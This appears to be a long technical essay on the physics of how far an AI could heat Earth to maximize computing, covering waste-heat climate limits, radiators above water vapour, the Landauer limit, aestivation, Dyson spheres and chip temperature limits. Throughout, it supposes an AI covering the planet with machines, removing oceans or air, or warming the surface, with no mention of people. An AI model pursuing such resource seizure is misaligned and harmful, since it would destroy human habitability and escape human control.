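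### Balbi and Lingam's model of waste heat

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before its planet became uninhabitable. They balance the heat entering and leaving the surface with the equation

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = τσ*T*⁴.

Here *S* is the sunlight arriving at the planet, *A* is the fraction it reflects, and *Q* is the waste heat per square metre of surface. The term τ represents the whole atmosphere, which Balbi and Lingam model as a single layer of air that absorbs a fraction ε of the ground's infrared and sends half of that back down, so τ = 1 − ε/2. For the present Earth, τ is about 0.61.

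They keep *A* and τ fixed as the planet warms, which lets them write the new temperature in terms of the original temperature *T*₀ and the absorbed sunlight *F*:

*T* = *T*₀ (1 + *Q*/*F*)^(1/4).

The paper uses two danger points. Warming of 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Warming of 42 °C would bring the surface to about 330 K, where the upper air becomes wet enough for the planet to start losing its water to space. If energy use grows by about 1% a year, warming in the paper's model reaches both points within a thousand years of the start of growth.

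The formula requires 172 watts of waste heat per square metre to reach 330 K. With sunlight added, the planet would have to emit 410 watts per square metre, at least 100 more than a humid atmosphere can. The formula allows this much heat to escape because it treats the atmosphere as a single layer. Even if that layer absorbs all the ground's infrared, it sends half upwards, so τ, the fraction of the ground's emission that leaves the planet, cannot fall below 0.5. On Venus, the fraction is about 1%.

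The model also underestimates milder warming. Near present temperatures, its outgoing infrared rises by 3.3 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, compared with about 2 in climate models. Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations of the United States and western Europe with 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat. The model gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They consider this good agreement but warn that the model probably underestimates warming because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere.

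These simplifications have little effect on their main conclusion because exponential growth quickly makes up a factor of four. At 1% a year, waste heat would climb from today's 0.04 watts per square metre to 42 in about 700 years and to 172 in about 840. But the factor of four matters a great deal for an AI trying to fit as many machines as possible on the planet. Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate that energy use could grow 22,000-fold before the surface reaches 373 K needs the same correction, since a wet Earth could enter a runaway greenhouse at about a twentieth of that energy use.

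Balbi and Lingam model solar power separately. In their model, perfectly black panels add heat equal to 30% of the energy they collect, the share of sunlight that Earth now reflects, and covering the planet with them would take it past the ceiling. But most of that reflection comes from clouds, and panels on the ground beneath them would not reduce it. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that making all land as dark as the ocean would add only 5 watts per square metre. An AI using ground-based solar panels would therefore be unlikely to reach the ceiling unless it also got rid of clouds.

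### Radiators above the water vapour

The ceiling applies to the heat that wet air emits. Radiation that goes straight from a hot object to space adds to that heat, so an engineer could try to send heat past the vapour.

Roughly nine tenths of the atmosphere's water vapour lies below 4.5 kilometres, which is about the height of the Tibetan Plateau. The plateau covers some 2.5 million square kilometres. Black radiators over all of it at 600 K would emit 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, nearly as much as the margin of 42 watts per square metre adds up to over the whole planet. The vapour above the plateau would still absorb a good part of this.

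A radiator 12 kilometres up would have almost no water vapour above it. It would still have carbon dioxide overhead, because that gas mixes evenly through the air. But carbon dioxide's two main absorption bands cover only about a tenth of what a black surface emits at 600 K. Thin air also carries less heat away from the hot panels. Putting radiators that high would be difficult, because the tallest building in the world is 828 metres high and an AI would need towers or balloons that could hold up both the panels and the pipes carrying heat to them.

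### Radiators that use the gaps

A second approach keeps the radiators near the ground and uses the wavelengths that air lets through. Hotter surfaces emit at shorter wavelengths. Emission peaks near 10 micrometres at 288 K and near 4.8 micrometres at 600 K, and the 600 K peak is close to the gap in water vapour's absorption around 4 micrometres.

A black surface emits over a broad range of wavelengths, so only part of its output falls within the two gaps. At 600 K, about 21% lies between 8 and 12 micrometres and another 7% between 3.5 and 4.1. A third of the output lies between 5 and 8 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs strongly. In dry, clear air, at most about 2,000 of the 7,348 watts per square metre would reach space through the gaps. The air would absorb most of the rest, and that heat would then count against the ceiling.

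A coating that emits only in the gaps would avoid this, because it would put little heat into the air. The radiator would then shed about 2,000 watts per square metre instead of 7,348, which is still more than 20 times what ground at 288 K emits in the same gaps. Thick cloud absorbs across the whole infrared, so such radiators would work best in deserts or above the clouds. They would also need a cool climate, because at a surface temperature of 320 K the continuum would block about 95% of the emission between 8 and 12 micrometres.

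### Removing the water or the air

An AI could instead change the atmosphere. The simplified calculations in *Hot Hydrogen Climates near the inner edge of the Habitable Zone* (2019) treat every gas except water vapour as transparent to infrared, so outgoing infrared stays close to σ*T*⁴ when the air is too cold to hold much vapour. In the climate simulations of *Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018), planets with wider dry regions at low latitudes radiated more heat to space before a runaway greenhouse began.

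Drying the air alone would achieve little, because evaporation replaces the vapour within weeks. The AI would have to remove the oceans or cover them. Throwing them into space would take at least 8.8 × 10²⁸ joules, which is about 24 times the energy needed to boil them, or as much as Earth absorbs from sunlight in 23,000 years. Oceans can also be lost naturally, as sunlight splits water in the upper air and the hydrogen escapes, but this takes a few hundred million years. A watertight cover would stop evaporation with far less energy, but it would have to span 70% of the globe.

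The air weighs much less than the oceans, and expelling it would take as much energy as Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 80 years. Removing the air would not help for long if the oceans were left uncovered, because water would evaporate and form a new atmosphere of vapour. On an Earth with neither open water nor air, hot ground would shed heat according to the fourth-power law, as in the simple argument.

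### Keeping the ground cool beneath hot radiators

The ground beneath a hot radiator need not be hot. A flat panel at 600 K radiates equally upwards and downwards, but ordinary insulation can block most of the downward heat. High in the atmosphere, where the air is thin, a polished underside and ten layers of metal foil, each surface with an emissivity of 0.05, would cut the radiation reaching the ground to about 17 watts per square metre of panel. Near sea level, where air between the foils would conduct heat, half a metre of mineral wool would let through about 40 watts per square metre.

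The air above the radiators would return more heat to the surface than the foil would leak. Suppose raised radiators at 600 K cover 5% of the planet and carbon dioxide absorbs a tenth of their emission. Air emits both upwards and downwards, so about half of that tenth would return. Averaged over the globe, this is 18 watts per square metre, enough to warm the surface by roughly 9 °C if each 2 watts per square metre adds one degree. The foil would leak less than 1 watt per square metre on the same global average. A radiator coating that emits little in the carbon dioxide bands would reduce the heat returned by the air.

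These radiators would shed 1.9 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 9,400 times present energy use. Without them, a hot, wet Earth could shed 1,100 to 1,800 times present use at any surface temperature below about 1,400 K. The AI would have to collect nearly all of its waste heat for the radiators, because if a tenth of it leaked into the surroundings, it would use up most of the 42-watt margin. If the machines ran cooler than 600 K, the AI would also need heat pumps and the power to run them.

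A hotter surface would make the radiators less effective. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that warming the surface from 290 to 330 K would increase the proportion of water vapour in the stratosphere 21-fold. The wet layer below would also grow taller, so the radiators would need to be higher to clear it. An AI that built them while Earth still had oceans would therefore have an engineering reason to keep the surface cool.

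## How temperature changes the energy cost of computing

Radiators that stand above the water vapour, or on a planet without oceans, can shed heat in proportion to the fourth power of their absolute temperature. But an AI that wanted computing would try to maximize operations rather than power use, and a hot machine may need more energy per operation than a cold one. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, rises in proportion to absolute temperature.

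### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. Erasing the bit means putting it into a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before, so two possible starting states lead to one result. The basic laws of physics, however, always take different starting states to different final states, so in principle any process could run backwards.

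Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that when a computer clears a bit, the information about whether it was 0 or 1 has to go somewhere. If the information goes into another bit of the computer, the computer has moved it, not erased it. Otherwise it ends up in the microscopic motion of molecules, which is heat.

A model that goes back to the physicist Leo Szilard gives the amount. A single gas molecule moves around in a box at temperature *T*, and a partition divides the box in half. The molecule on the left stands for 0, and on the right for 1. To erase the bit, we take out the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. The molecule keeps hitting the piston as it advances. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts a pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so halving the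 volume takes at least this much work:

*W* = *kT* ln 2.

The molecule is still at temperature *T* afterwards and has no more energy than before, so all the work has passed into the walls of the box as heat. A hotter molecule hits the piston harder, which is why pushing the piston takes more work at higher temperatures.

The Landauer limit, which Rolf Landauer of IBM published in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and 5.74 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 600 K. A computer can reach this limit only by erasing infinitely slowly, so real computers use more energy.

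The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. AND loses information because three different pairs of inputs all give 0. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, doesn't, because you can always work out the input from the output. Reversible computers use only operations that lose no information, so they could in principle go below the limit. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, calculates that they could outperform conventional computers at almost any size, although they would still have to shed some heat.

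### Throughput from a fixed radiating surface

Suppose first that computing is area-limited. Each square metre of an ideal black radiator sheds σ*T*⁴ watts, and each erasure adds at least *kT* ln 2 joules to the heat. Dividing one by the other gives the largest number of erasures per second that a square metre can support:

σ*T*⁴ / (*kT* ln 2) = σ*T*³ / (*k* ln 2).

Throughput grows with the cube of the temperature. Going from 300 K to 600 K multiplies the heat the surface radiates by 16 and doubles the energy needed for each erasure, so the same surface supports eight times as many erasures per second. The table also shows the number of erasures per joule, which falls as the temperature rises.

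| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Least energy per erasure | Erasures per second per square metre | Erasures per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 459 W | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 373 K | 1,098 W | 3.57 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 600 K | 7,348 W | 5.74 × 10⁻²¹ J | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 800 K | 23,200 W | 7.66 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

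On the airless Earth, a hotter surface still supports more computing, but the gain is smaller than the increase in heat it can shed, because each erasure takes more energy at higher temperatures. A surface at 600 K can shed about eight times as much machine heat as one at 373 K, but supports only about five times as many erasures. At 800 K, the surface can shed 27 times as much heat as at 373 K and support about 12 times as many erasures.

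The temperature in the formula is that of the radiator, even if the chips are colder. Suppose a chip at 300 K sends its heat to a radiator at 600 K through a perfect heat pump. Erasing a bit in the chip takes 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and pumping that heat to the radiator takes another 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The total equals the energy needed to erase the bit at 600 K, so at the Landauer limit, refrigerating the chip neither saves nor wastes energy.

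Adding more machinery under the same surface does not help either. Earley finds that the throughput of a sphere packed with conventional computers grows with its surface area, not its volume, because power has to enter and heat has to leave through the surface. In a large sphere, only enough machinery to fill a thin outer shell could run at any time. The same constraint makes radiator towers useless on a planet already covered with radiators.

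### Throughput from a fixed energy supply

An AI's computing is energy-limited if it could shed more heat but has no more power to use. With *P* watts, it can erase at most *P*/(*kT* ln 2) bits per second, so doubling the absolute temperature *T* halves its maximum throughput. It therefore computes the most by running as cold as the available surface allows.

If Earth ran on sunlight alone, letting the surface warm up would not bring solar panels on the ground any more light. Earth already sheds as much heat as it absorbs from the Sun, and the panels would add little to that heat.

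A hotter surface would make sunlight less useful for computing. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) gives a formula for the largest share of sunlight that a machine can turn into useful work when its surroundings are at a given temperature. The share is about 93% at 288 K and 86% at 600 K. Erasing a bit also takes more energy at 600 K, so a sunlit Earth at that temperature could do at most 44% of the computing it could do at 288 K. An AI would have to strengthen the greenhouse effect enormously to make the surface that hot.

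An AI would therefore have a reason to run Earth hot only if it could get enough power from fusion, fission or space. Holding an airless Earth at 600 K takes about 30 times as much power as the planet absorbs from sunlight.

### The case for waiting until the universe is cold

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposes that we see no sign of alien civilisations because the oldest ones have gathered their resources and are now asleep, waiting until the universe cools and computing takes less energy. The paper calls this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer counterpart of hibernation.

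The radiation left over from the Big Bang fills all of space and is now at 2.7 K. It will cool as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will no longer set the background temperature, which will stay at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K because of the expansion itself. If computing uses only the energy required by the Landauer limit, a joule used then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used at today's background temperature. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of Earth, converted entirely into energy, could then power more computing than the whole observable universe could now.

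They also compare using energy quickly with using it slowly. A black sphere of fixed size that uses power *P* settles at a temperature proportional to *P*^(1/4), if little heat reaches it from outside. Its erasures per second grow as *P*^(3/4), which is the *T*³ result written in terms of power. But if the sphere has a fixed store of energy, the total number of erasures it can make falls as *P*^(−1/4). For example, using the store 16 times as fast doubles the temperature. The sphere then makes eight times as many erasures per second, but for only a sixteenth of the time, so it makes half as many in all.

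A surface near absolute zero radiates almost no heat, so an extremely cold computer can erase bits only very slowly. In one example from Sandberg and colleagues, a civilisation fills a sphere 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light years) in radius. At 10⁻³⁰ K, it would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting while it still had other places to put its entropy, the physical measure of disorder. They argue that erasing information uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum possible for its energy. Erasing one bit of information takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature.

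An ideal engine can run on the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one and power a machine that erases bits, while the colder body takes up the entropy. This can continue until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of erasures depends on how far apart their temperatures were at the start, not on the temperature of outer space. The universe today is full of matter at unequal temperatures, so a civilisation could carry out all these erasures now without losing any it might have made later.

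According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up all the differences within it. Sandberg and colleagues reach a different answer because they assume a store of energy that can supply work but cannot absorb entropy, so the entropy can only go into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues also correct the claim that cooling is inherently wasteful. Cooling a machine takes negentropy, but an ideal refrigerator running in reverse could recover it when the machine warmed up again.

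The reply removes the reason to postpone computing for a trillion years, but a hot radiator still wastes energy. An ideal engine with its cold side at 300 K could have turned half of the heat that leaves Earth at 600 K into work. An AI that radiates at 600 K loses this work because it lacks the surface area to radiate at 300 K.

Whether running hotter is worthwhile depends on how long the AI plans to keep computing with the fuel it has. If it used the deuterium in the oceans as fast as an airless Earth could shed the heat, the fuel would last about a million years at 373 K. At 600 K it would last about 140,000 years and allow 38% fewer erasures in total. An AI that cared only about the total would prefer the cooler planet. The hotter planet would suit an AI that has reason to compute quickly, such as one that needs to design and launch its probes before more galaxies pass out of reach, or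 one that expects to have much larger sources of energy long before the deuterium runs out.

### Machines around a star

Both cases appear in the literature on Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical swarms of machines around a star that capture much of its light. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asks how a builder should arrange a given amount of material to get the most computing from it. His starting point is the entropy that a black surface of area *A* sends into space. Since each erasure creates at least *k* ln 2 of entropy, a machine with that surface can make at most

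(4/3)*A*σ*T*³ / (*k* ln 2)

erasures per second.

The formula contains the same *T*³ as before, multiplied by 4/3 because radiation carries a third more entropy than the heat divided by the surface temperature. Wright explains this by imagining a radiator that starts very cold and takes on heat in tiny steps. The first erasures happen at a low temperature and take little energy, and only the last ones take the full *kT* ln 2, so the average energy per erasure is three quarters of that. The factor is the same at every temperature, so it does not affect the comparison between hot and cold. Starlight also brings in entropy, which uses part of the radiator's capacity to carry entropy away. For a machine at 300 K near the Sun, this reduces the computing by about 5%.

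A builder with only enough material for one small satellite should put it very close to the star. Moving the satellite inwards makes it hotter, which raises the energy needed for each erasure, but the extra light outweighs the lost efficiency until the satellite is nearly as hot as the star. By Wright's formula for computing, the best place for a small satellite is about 1.8 stellar radii from the star's centre. Around the Sun, the satellite would be at roughly 4,300 K, above the melting point of tungsten. Wright points out that in practice the builder would have to keep the satellite far enough out for its parts to work.

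Scharf and Witkowski find a similar result for starlight-powered computing on a planet's surface. The upper limit on computing per square metre is highest for a planet so close to a Sun-like star that its surface is at about 3,670 K. This is consistent with the finding that a sunlit Earth should stay cool, because their planet is hot from receiving far more sunlight, while Earth would have to become hot on the sunlight it already gets.

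If material is unlimited, the answer reverses. Once the swarm captures all the star's light, the builder can compute more only by spreading the machines over a larger, colder sphere. In Wright's calculation, throughput grows as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the material adds only about 20%. In an earlier review, Wright (2020) estimates that a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit would be at 390 K and could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. The largest and coldest sphere that made sense, at about 4 K, could perform 10⁴⁹, a hundred times as many, but would need some 90 million times the radiating area. Wright therefore expects real Dyson spheres to be fairly warm, since material probably takes effort to obtain.

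Like the builder with one satellite, an AI confined to Earth's surface has a fixed radiating area, so it can run more machines only by running hotter. Wright's result supports the argument from heat in this case, although the AI has to generate the extra power instead of moving closer to the Sun. The support is weaker if the AI can keep adding panels in space.

Wright also analyzes the Matrioshka brain, a popular design of nested Dyson spheres in which each sphere runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. At the Landauer limit, the maximum number of erasures depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost sphere, so the inner spheres add nothing. Inner spheres can help if the computers are so inefficient that the energy they use per operation does not depend on temperature. A colder machine can then reuse a hotter machine's waste heat without using more energy per operation.

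### How far present chips are from the limit

According to Scharf and Witkowski, an average modern digital system uses millions of times more energy than the Landauer limit. Earley puts the ratio at around 10⁸ and attributes it to the demands of speed and reliability.

Much of the disagreement may come from what counts as an operation. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about 10¹⁵ additions or multiplications per second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per addition or multiplication, or 240 million times the Landauer limit at 300 K. But multiplying two numbers takes many single-bit steps. Scharf and Witkowski assume about 32² steps for 32-bit numbers, which suggests 16², or 256, for 16-bit numbers. On that count, the H100 uses about a million times the Landauer limit per single-bit step.

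Engineers could not close the whole gap even with perfect components, because heat causes errors. A memory cell holds its bit behind an energy barrier. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the chance that thermal motion carries the bit over the barrier is proportional to *e*^(−*B*/*kT*), where *B* is the barrier's height. If a barrier is 40 times *kT* at 300 K, it is only 20 times *kT* at 600 K, and errors become about 500 million times more likely. The designer would have to double the barrier's height to keep the same error rate. A reliable machine might therefore need tens of times the Landauer limit for each operation, but this energy would still rise in proportion to temperature, so the *T*³ result would still hold.

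For an AI limited by how much heat its surface can radiate, the gap between chips and the limit means that better chips would increase throughput far more than a hotter planet would. Cutting the energy per operation to an eighth gives eight times the throughput with no warming, the same gain an ideal machine gets by going from 300 K to 600 K. If chips really are a million times above the limit, an AI could make such a cut six times and still have room for improvement.

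The inefficiency of present chips is a reason to expect the AI to improve efficiency first, but the gains from efficiency and temperature multiply. If the AI has made its chips as efficient as it can and still wants more computing from the same planet, it can only change the temperature. The inefficiency of present chips may therefore delay the point at which heat becomes attractive, but it doesn't rule it out.

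### The temperature at which throughput peaks

Because real machines are so far above the Landauer limit, their energy per operation need not rise in proportion to temperature. Call it *E*(*T*), whatever its form. Each square metre of radiator then supports

σ*T*⁴ / *E*(*T*)

operations per second. Raising the temperature by 1% increases the heat shed by about 4%. If *E* rises by less than 4%, the AI gains throughput, and if *E* rises by more, the AI loses some. Throughput is greatest at the temperature where a further 1% of warming raises the energy per operation by exactly 4%. In the notation of calculus, this is the point where d ln *E* / d ln *T* = 4.

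Throughput never peaks for a machine at the Landauer limit, because its energy per operation rises by only 1% for each 1% rise in absolute temperature. Nor does it peak for a machine whose energy per operation is constant. That machine's throughput grows as the fourth power of temperature until the machine breaks. A peak appears only if energy per operation climbs steeply with temperature. If it doubled with every 100 degrees of warming, throughput would peak at 577 K. If it doubled with every 50 degrees, the peak would be at 289 K, about Earth's present average temperature, and the AI would gain no throughput from a hotter planet.

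Scharf and Witkowski show that such a response can matter more than thermodynamics in setting the best temperature. Their peak of 3,670 K assumes that only the laws of thermodynamics limit the computing. When they also include how biochemical reactions speed up with warmth and then fail as enzymes stop working, the best location moves outward to roughly the zone where a planet could have liquid water.

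The 4% figure holds for radiators that face open space and receive little outside heat. An airless Earth must also shed the sunlight it absorbs, so a 1% rise in temperature increases the heat machines can release by about 10% at 288 K and about 4% at 600 K. Under a wet atmosphere, this increase falls to zero once outgoing infrared reaches its maximum, and further warming only raises the energy needed for each computation.

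The energy per operation of present chips at first changes little with temperature, which favours running them hot. As they warm, the energy lost to leakage grows much faster than the temperature, so the temperature at which their throughput peaks depends mainly on how hot they get before leakage dominates their energy use.

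## What temperatures electronics can survive

How hot electronics can run depends on how much computing they need to do. If Earth's surface were at 100 °C, Nvidia's H100 processor would overheat even before it produced any heat of its own. Silicon carbide circuits have run for more than a year at 500 °C, but they had fewer than 200 transistors per chip, compared with 80 billion on the H100.

### What heat does to a silicon transistor

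A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current between two others. Pure silicon hardly conducts at room temperature because nearly all its electrons are bound to atoms. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to supply mobile charge carriers where they are needed.

Heat frees more carriers throughout the crystal, including places where the design needs none. Their density is proportional to

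*T*^(3/2) *e*^(−*E*/2*kT*),

where *E* is the band gap, the energy it takes to free an electron. In silicon, the band gap is about 1.12 electronvolts (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). At 300 K, heat frees about 10¹⁰ carriers per cubic centimetre. At 400 K there are several hundred times as many, and at 600 K more than 100,000 times as many. Lightly doped silicon may contain only 10¹⁵ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, so at about 270 °C heat supplies as many carriers as the dopants do. The boundaries between differently doped regions, which are supposed to block current, then stop working.

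Transistors run into trouble well before that, because they never switch off completely. When the gate voltage drops below a certain threshold, the current falls exponentially but doesn't reach zero. In an ordinary transistor, a tenfold drop in current takes a change in gate voltage of at least

(*kT*/*q*) ln 10,

where *q* is the charge of an electron. This is about 60 millivolts at 300 K and 119 millivolts at 600 K. It grows with temperature because the gate holds electrons back with an energy barrier, and hot electrons get over a barrier more easily.

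A transistor whose gate is 300 millivolts below the threshold is off, but it still leaks current. At 300 K, it passes about a hundred-thousandth of the current it passes at the threshold, and at 600 K about a three-hundredth. The threshold also drops as the chip warms, which makes the leakage worse. An AI processor has tens of billions of transistors, so their small leaks add up. Heat also speeds up leakage in the memory beside the processor, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The faster the charge leaks away, the more often the memory has to rewrite its data.

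Heat also shortens a chip's life. The current in a thin wire gradually pushes metal atoms along until a gap opens, and the insulating layers collect defects until current breaks through. In both cases, atoms or electrons have to cross energy barriers, so the damage speeds up roughly exponentially with temperature. A typical barrier for copper wires is 0.9 electronvolts, which means a wire wears out about twice as fast at 97 °C as at 87 °C, and 18 times as fast at 127 °C.

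### The limits of present chips

Nvidia (2022) qualified the H100 at an average processor temperature of 87 °C, with its memory at up to 95 °C. Software starts to slow the chip when it gets too hot. The hardware halves the clock speed at 2 °C above that point and shuts the card down at 5 °C above it.

Silicon can work at higher temperatures when it does less work. Car manufacturers need chips that survive next to engines, and the most demanding grade in the industry's AEC-Q100 standard covers surroundings from −40 to 150 °C, according to NASA. Texas Instruments (2023) makes microcontrollers (small computers that control equipment) that meet this grade with their silicon at up to 155 °C. In air at 150 °C, the silicon can be only five degrees warmer than the air, so the chip can't release much heat. When the chip uses its internal voltage supply, users have to limit its clock frequency, its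 output current and how often it rewrites its flash memory.

A radiator at 155 °C would shed twice as much heat per square metre as one at 87 °C. Ordinary silicon can't run reliably much above 155 °C. Serious reliability problems begin at about 200 °C, according to *High-temperature memristors enabled by interfacial engineering* (2026) by Zhao, Jorgensen and colleagues, who built one of the hot memories described below. Building the transistors on a layer of insulator removes some of the paths through which current leaks and extends the useful range to around 300 °C.

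### What warmer chips cost in power and failures

The most useful measurements of power come from an older processor, the Nvidia K20 graphics chip. Price, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing performance-per-watt on GPUs in High Performance Computing*, water-cooled a K20 and ran a program that combines signals from radio telescopes. They varied the water flow to change the chip's temperature and kept the clock at 705 megahertz. As the chip warmed from 30 to 90 °C, calculations per joule fell from 13.5 to 12.4 billion, so each calculation took about 9% more energy.

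An ideal radiator can shed roughly twice as much heat at 90 °C as at 30 °C. An AI limited by radiator area would therefore have gotten a good deal more throughput by running this chip at the higher temperature, provided the radiator warmed along with the chip.

Price and colleagues also saved much more energy by lowering the voltage, raising the clock to 905 megahertz and keeping the chip at 30 °C, which gave 18.3 billion calculations per joule. At that voltage and clock speed, which were the most efficient, the chip gave wrong answers only above 70 °C, so a hotter chip would need a higher voltage or a slower clock.

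*Cooling Matters* (2025) compares liquid-cooled and air-cooled H100 servers. The liquid-cooled chips stayed cooler, and in a stress test they computed faster and drew less power. In everyday work, however, liquid cooling increased operations per processor by only 0.03%. The air-cooled servers also used power to run their internal fans, so not all of the power saving came from lower leakage.

Evidence on failures is thinner. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) summarises work on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The researchers suggested that changes in temperature over time may contribute more to graphics processor failures than the temperature itself. That would favour an AI that kept its machines steadily hot. But Summit's processors were water-cooled, so we can't tell from its failure records how such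 chips would hold up at 150 °C.

### Where silicon's throughput peaks

For a given radiator, warming stops increasing the rate of computation once a further 1% rise in absolute temperature raises the energy per operation by more than 4%. We can apply this rule separately to the energy chips use for switching and the energy they lose to leakage.

Switching a transistor charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. Warming doesn't change this energy if the voltage stays the same, but a hot transistor needs a larger voltage swing to turn off as completely as a cold one. If the designer raises the voltage in proportion to absolute temperature, switching energy grows as *T*². A radiator at 600 K sheds 16 times as much heat as it does at 300 K, while each operation takes four times as much energy, so throughput still rises fourfold.

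Leakage grows much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that it is proportional to the density of carriers that heat frees in silicon. At 400 K, that density rises by about 18% for each 1% (4 K) rise in temperature. If switching energy stays constant and leakage makes up a share *f* of total power, energy per operation rises by 18*f*% for the same 1% rise. This reaches the 4% limit, and throughput peaks, when *f* is about 0.22. If the voltage also has to rise with temperature, throughput peaks when *f* is only an eighth.

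A chip that loses 4% of its power to leakage at 360 K (87 °C) would lose 22% at about 400 K (127 °C). That warming would increase its throughput by about 23%. A chip that already loses a fifth of its power to leakage at 360 K would gain nothing from running hotter.

We can do the same with the K20, although this means going well beyond the measurements. Price and colleagues fitted its power use with the formula

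*P* = *aT*² *e*^(−*b*/*T*) + *c*,

where *a* is 1.00, *b* is 3,210 and *c* is 149 watts at the default clock. The part that depends on temperature comes to about 2 watts at 30 °C and 19 watts at 90 °C. At 90 °C, each further 1% of warming raises total power by only about 1.2%. If the formula held at higher temperatures and the chip kept working at the same speed, throughput would peak near 430 K, or about 160 °C, with leakage at roughly two fifths of the total. This peak is hotter than in the illustration because the K20's leakage grew more slowly than silicon's carrier density. Even so, the AI would get only about 30% more throughput from each square metre of radiator than at 90 °C.

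Wear could set a similar limit even if chips had no leakage. Suppose making a chip takes 1% as much energy as running it for its whole life at 360 K, and the chip fails when its copper wires wear out. At 400 K, it would wear out 18 times as fast, so making replacements would take 18% as much energy as running them. The extra wear from warming the chips by another 1%, or 4 K, would then raise the total energy per operation by about 4%.

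These estimates put the best temperature for silicon between about 90 and 160 °C. A designer could raise it by using transistors that leak less, which usually means making them slower or raising their voltage. All of the estimates are far below 327 °C, where an airless Earth could shed eight times as much machine heat as at 100 °C.

### Why data centres use warm water

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's new Vera Rubin computers could take in cooling water at 45 °C. Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* quotes him as saying that data centres would then not need chillers to refrigerate the water.

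Nvidia explained the design later that year in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. A mixture of water and antifreeze enters the rack at up to 45 °C, flows through metal plates pressed against the processors, and leaves at about 55 °C. It then passes through large outdoor radiators, where air carries the heat away, and returns to the rack. The plates remove heat well enough to keep the chips within their usual temperature limits even with liquid this warm.

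Operators accept warmer coolant because refrigeration uses a lot of electricity. Nvidia estimates that cooling has used up to 40% of a data centre's electricity in the past. For most of the year, evaporating water cooled the Summit supercomputer, and the building used about 11% more power than the computers alone. In summer, when operators had to chill the water, that rose to 22%. Warmer coolant can also save the water that cooling towers evaporate, which Nvidia estimates at 2.6 million gallons a year for each megawatt of computing.

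Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026) argues that data centres will still need chillers even if the processors don't. Business Today (2026) reports that Nvidia itself expects data centres in some climates to need them for about 1% of the year.

The industry's move towards warmer coolant saves energy only because the outdoor air is cooler than the coolant. If the air were at 60 °C, Nvidia's outdoor radiators would heat the water instead of cooling it, and the operator would have to buy chillers again. An AI that relied on present data centres would therefore have reason to keep the climate cool. It would gain from a hotter surface only if its chips, or their cooling equipment, could work at the higher temperature.

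### Silicon carbide circuits at 500 °C

Materials with wider band gaps can work at much higher temperatures. The band gap of silicon carbide is about 3.2 electronvolts, nearly three times that of silicon. At 500 °C, heat frees roughly as many carriers in silicon carbide as it does in silicon at room temperature.

NASA's Glenn Research Center has developed silicon carbide circuits for engines, deep wells and the surface of Venus. In their transistors, a junction inside the crystal controls the current. They have no thin oxide layer under the gate, because such layers break down in long use at 500 °C. The engineers also had to replace nearly everything around the transistors, using tantalum silicide for the wires on the chip and ceramic packages with platinum and gold connections.

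*Progressing -190 °C to +500 °C Durable SiC JFET ICs* (Neudeck, Spry and colleagues, 2020) reports that a silicon carbide memory chip with 195 transistors still worked after 421 days in an oven at 500 °C. Other chips ran for 60 days without cooling or protective casing in a chamber that reproduced the surface of Venus, with corrosive gas at 460 °C and about 92 times Earth's atmospheric pressure. In separate tests, simple logic gates worked at 812 °C, and a ring oscillator (a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping) worked at 961 °C.

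Neudeck and colleagues tested fewer than ten chips in each of these experiments, so the failure rate is uncertain. When chips failed after long use, the insulating layers had usually cracked and let oxygen reach the metal, while the silicon carbide itself did not fail.

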